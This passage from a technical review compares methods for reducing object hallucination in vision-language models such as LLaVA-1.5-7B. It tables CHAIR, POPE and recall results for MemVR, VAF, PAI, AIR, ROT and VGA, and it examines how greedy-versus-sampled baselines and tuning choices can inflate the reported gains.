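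Very strong amplification can improve CHAIR scores without improving the captions. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues raised the maximum amplification factor for Qwen3-VL-8B from 1.3 to 2.0, CHAIR-S fell from 46.0 to 7.4, but F1, which also accounts for objects a caption leaves out, fell from 75.2 to 55.9.

### Both remedies under one setup

Very few experiments directly compare re-injection with amplification. Zhu and colleagues, who developed the crop-based method AIR, compared it with MemVR and VAF. Du and colleagues compared ROT with MemVR and with Vissink, a 2025 method built around attention sinks in the image. Zhao and colleagues tested only methods that act on attention, but they also used LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model for all the results in the table. POPE scores are accuracies averaged over the subsets each group reported, and a dash marks a figure the group didn't report.

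| Tests by | Method | CHAIR-S | Recall | Caption length | POPE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Ordinary model | 22.0 | – | up to 64 tokens | 79.0 | |
| | VAF | 20.4 | – | up to 64 tokens | 83.7 | 1% |
| | MemVR | 21.6 | – | up to 64 tokens | 84.6 | 22% |
| | AIR | 18.4 | – | up to 64 tokens | 85.0 | 23% |
| Du and colleagues | Ordinary model | 54.4 | 75.2 | 82.7 on average | 85.5 | |
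| | Vissink | 52.4 | 75.1 | 83.4 on average | 86.5 | – |
| | MemVR | 50.4 | – | – | 85.2 | – |
| | ROT | 33.0 | 75.6 | 85.1 on average | 86.6 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | Ordinary model | 52.2 | – | up to 512 tokens | 79.5 | |
| | PAI | 33.6 | – | up to 512 tokens | 78.5 | – |
| | VAF | 52.4 | – | up to 512 tokens | 77.2 | – |
| | TARAC | 43.0 | – | up to 512 tokens | 79.4 | – |
| | VGA | 29.8 | 70.4 | up to 512 tokens | 83.3 | 6% per token |

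MemVR and VAF performed about equally in a direct comparison. On captions of up to 64 tokens, VAF's CHAIR-S score was 1.2 points lower, which means six fewer captions with hallucinations out of 500. In a second test with a limit of 32 tokens, MemVR had two fewer such captions, and recall was almost identical (52.3% for MemVR and 52.4% for VAF). MemVR did slightly better on POPE but was much slower.

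VAF's worst result was on MMBench, the general benchmark, where LLaVA's score fell from 64.6 to 14.8, while MemVR left it unchanged. A score that low suggests the model had stopped giving usable answers, perhaps because the settings didn't suit the prompt format. The other two models had no such drop, so the problem may be with one run rather than with the method.

This study's GLM-4V-9B results for VAF and AIR deserve little weight. The two rows are identical on CHAIR, MME and MMBench, down to the second decimal of the MME total. Two different methods are unlikely to match so exactly unless neither had much effect or someone copied a row.

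#### How hard each method pushes

None of the table's three groups includes both MemVR and PAI, but the ordinary model's CHAIR-S is similar in the last two (54.4 and 52.2), which allows a rough comparison. MemVR improved CHAIR-S by 4.0 points and PAI improved it by 18.6. PAI's F1 also rose, from 76.1 to 77.1, so its improvement didn't come from omitting objects. On this evidence, plain amplification works much better than feature injection.

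But PAI's gain varies between papers. In *See Only When Needed*, the attention part of PAI improved CHAIR-S by only 1.8 points on what appears to be the same model. The strength α may account for some of the difference. Zhao and colleagues used 0.5, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues used 0.2 on newer models. *See Only When Needed* mentions only default settings.

VGA shows how much such results can depend on tuning. On a separate set of tuning images, the ordinary model had a CHAIR-S of 49.6. This fell to 43.4 with β at 0.15, 32.8 at 0.20 and 11.8 at 0.25. F1 stayed near 77 for the first two settings but dropped to 69 for the third. A small change in β moved CHAIR-S by more than the gap between most published methods. A fair comparison would tune each method to the same recall and then compare hallucinations. Du and colleagues report recall for most of their methods but not for MemVR, so part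 of MemVR's four-point improvement could come from leaving objects out.

### A baseline that moves

A model can choose its next word greedily, by always taking the most likely one, or it can sample from the probabilities. The choice makes a large difference to accuracy on yes/no questions. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% on a set of questions, and "yes" is right 70% of the time. Greedy decoding gets 70% right, while sampling gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. A method that decodes greedily would therefore appear to gain 12 points over a sampled baseline without using the image any better.

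This may explain most of MemVR's largest reported gain, which was on POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table compares the original figures for COCO images with the other two groups' figures.

| Tests by | Ordinary model | MemVR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 79.8 | 86.9 | +7.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 79.0 | 85.7 | +6.7 |
| Du and colleagues | 85.5 | 85.2 | −0.3 |

MemVR's scores differ by no more than two points, while the ordinary model's differ by more than six. Du and colleagues state that their baseline uses greedy decoding, and MemVR shows no gain over that baseline.

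Zhu and colleagues say they used greedy decoding throughout, which would count against this explanation. But their baseline scores for COCO and GQA images differ by at most 0.1 in all six columns, while the other methods score clearly differently on the two image sets. The COCO baseline therefore looks like a mistake. In the same study, MemVR improved Qwen-VL-Chat's POPE accuracy by only about 0.3 points on average.

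The question is still open, because a low baseline doesn't prove that someone used sampling. With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 79.5% over three image sets in Zhao and colleagues' tests, about the same as Zou and colleagues' average on the same sets. The wording of the question could also matter, since it can change how readily a model says "yes". Du and colleagues don't say which images their questions came from. Still, their comparison is the cleanest, and it found no benefit.

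*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that contrastive decoding has a similar problem. CAI illustrates how this can happen. With contrastive decoding, CAI's final probability for a word is λ times the probability with the image, minus (λ − 1) times the probability without it. In *See Only When Needed*, the best λ on one set of POPE questions was 3. If "yes" has a probability of 70% with the image and 50% without it, the formula gives 3 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.1 for "yes" and −0.1 for "no". Sampling then always picks "yes", as greedy decoding would, instead of picking it 70% of the time.

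Contrastive decoding supplied 6.5 of CAI's 8.9-point gain on A-OKVQA images, and the paper doesn't report whether the ordinary model used sampling. PAI's usual λ for LLaVA models, 1.1, would raise the 70% only to 72%. So the two full methods differ in much more than how they treat attention, and only the rows without contrastive decoding compare one method's amplification with the other's.

### Tests too short for the problem

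These experiments provide little evidence about long answers, because POPE requires only one word and most of the captions are short. The longest texts, Qwen3-VL-8B's captions in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' tests, averaged about 335 tokens. SAVAA reduced the share of hallucinated tokens in these captions from 5.6% to 4.9%, as judged by GPT-5-mini, without shortening them. The gain is small, but it suggests that amplification can still help after a few hundred tokens.

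It is unclear whether amplifying attention to the image tokens would still help after several thousand text tokens. For a 576-token image with equal attention scores, a boost that multiplies each image token's weight by 2.7 raises the image's share from 85% to 94% after 100 text tokens, but only from 12.6% to 28% after 4,000. A boost tuned on captions would therefore leave the image far below its early share in a long chain of reasoning. A boost large enough to restore that share would probably do severe damage at the start of the answer.

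None of the methods here increases its strength as the text gets longer. VGA comes closest in effect because it adds a fixed amount after the softmax. With β at 0.2, the image gets at least a sixth of the total weight on average across heads, however long the text. But for captions, VGA is designed to weaken its boost as the text grows, and nobody has tested it on long reasoning.

The closest thing to a test of amplification on long text is VisualSwap, the image-swapping test by Shi, Yang and colleagues. In the two 8B models, doubling the attention weights on the image recovered some of the accuracy lost after the swap, but less than a user's request to check the image did. So amplification can partly counteract a long text, even one that contradicts the image.

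### What only one of the remedies can do

Amplification can act on every word with almost no extra computation. PAI's attention change added 2% to the time per token, while each of ReGround's second looks adds roughly 1,500 tokens to the context. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that methods that edit attention weights don't work with FlashAttention, a fast implementation that never outputs those weights. VGA avoids this problem by adding its term to the result of the attention computation. If the unmodified model in PAI's comparison also ran without fast attention, the 2% figure excludes the slowdown from giving it up.

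Amplifying attention to the original image tokens can only reweight what the model has already stored, whereas re-injection adds a second copy of the image with new hidden states that reflect the question and the reasoning so far. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with repeated prompts, extra attention weight explained little of the gain from repetition, so amplification would probably not have reproduced it.

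Nor can it recover anything the encoder missed, such as a label too small to survive the first encoding. Inserting an enlarged crop can.

MemVR falls between re-injection and amplification. It gives deeper layers the projector's original output, which amplification can't do, but comparisons with VAF and with a greedy baseline give little sign that this helps much, at least in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The choice of method also depends on access to the model. Amplification and feature injection require changing the computation inside the network, which users of a closed model cannot do. They can still send the image again, at least between turns.

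The equivalence between copying and adding ln 2 suggests an experiment to compare the two remedies directly. At the same point in a long answer, one run would insert a second copy of the image, and another would start adding 0.69 to the attention scores of the original image tokens. If both did equally well, the copy's benefit would come from attention weight, and amplification would be the better choice because it takes less computation. If the copy did better, its nearness or its new hidden states would be responsible, and inserting a blank image instead would show whether the picture's content mattered.
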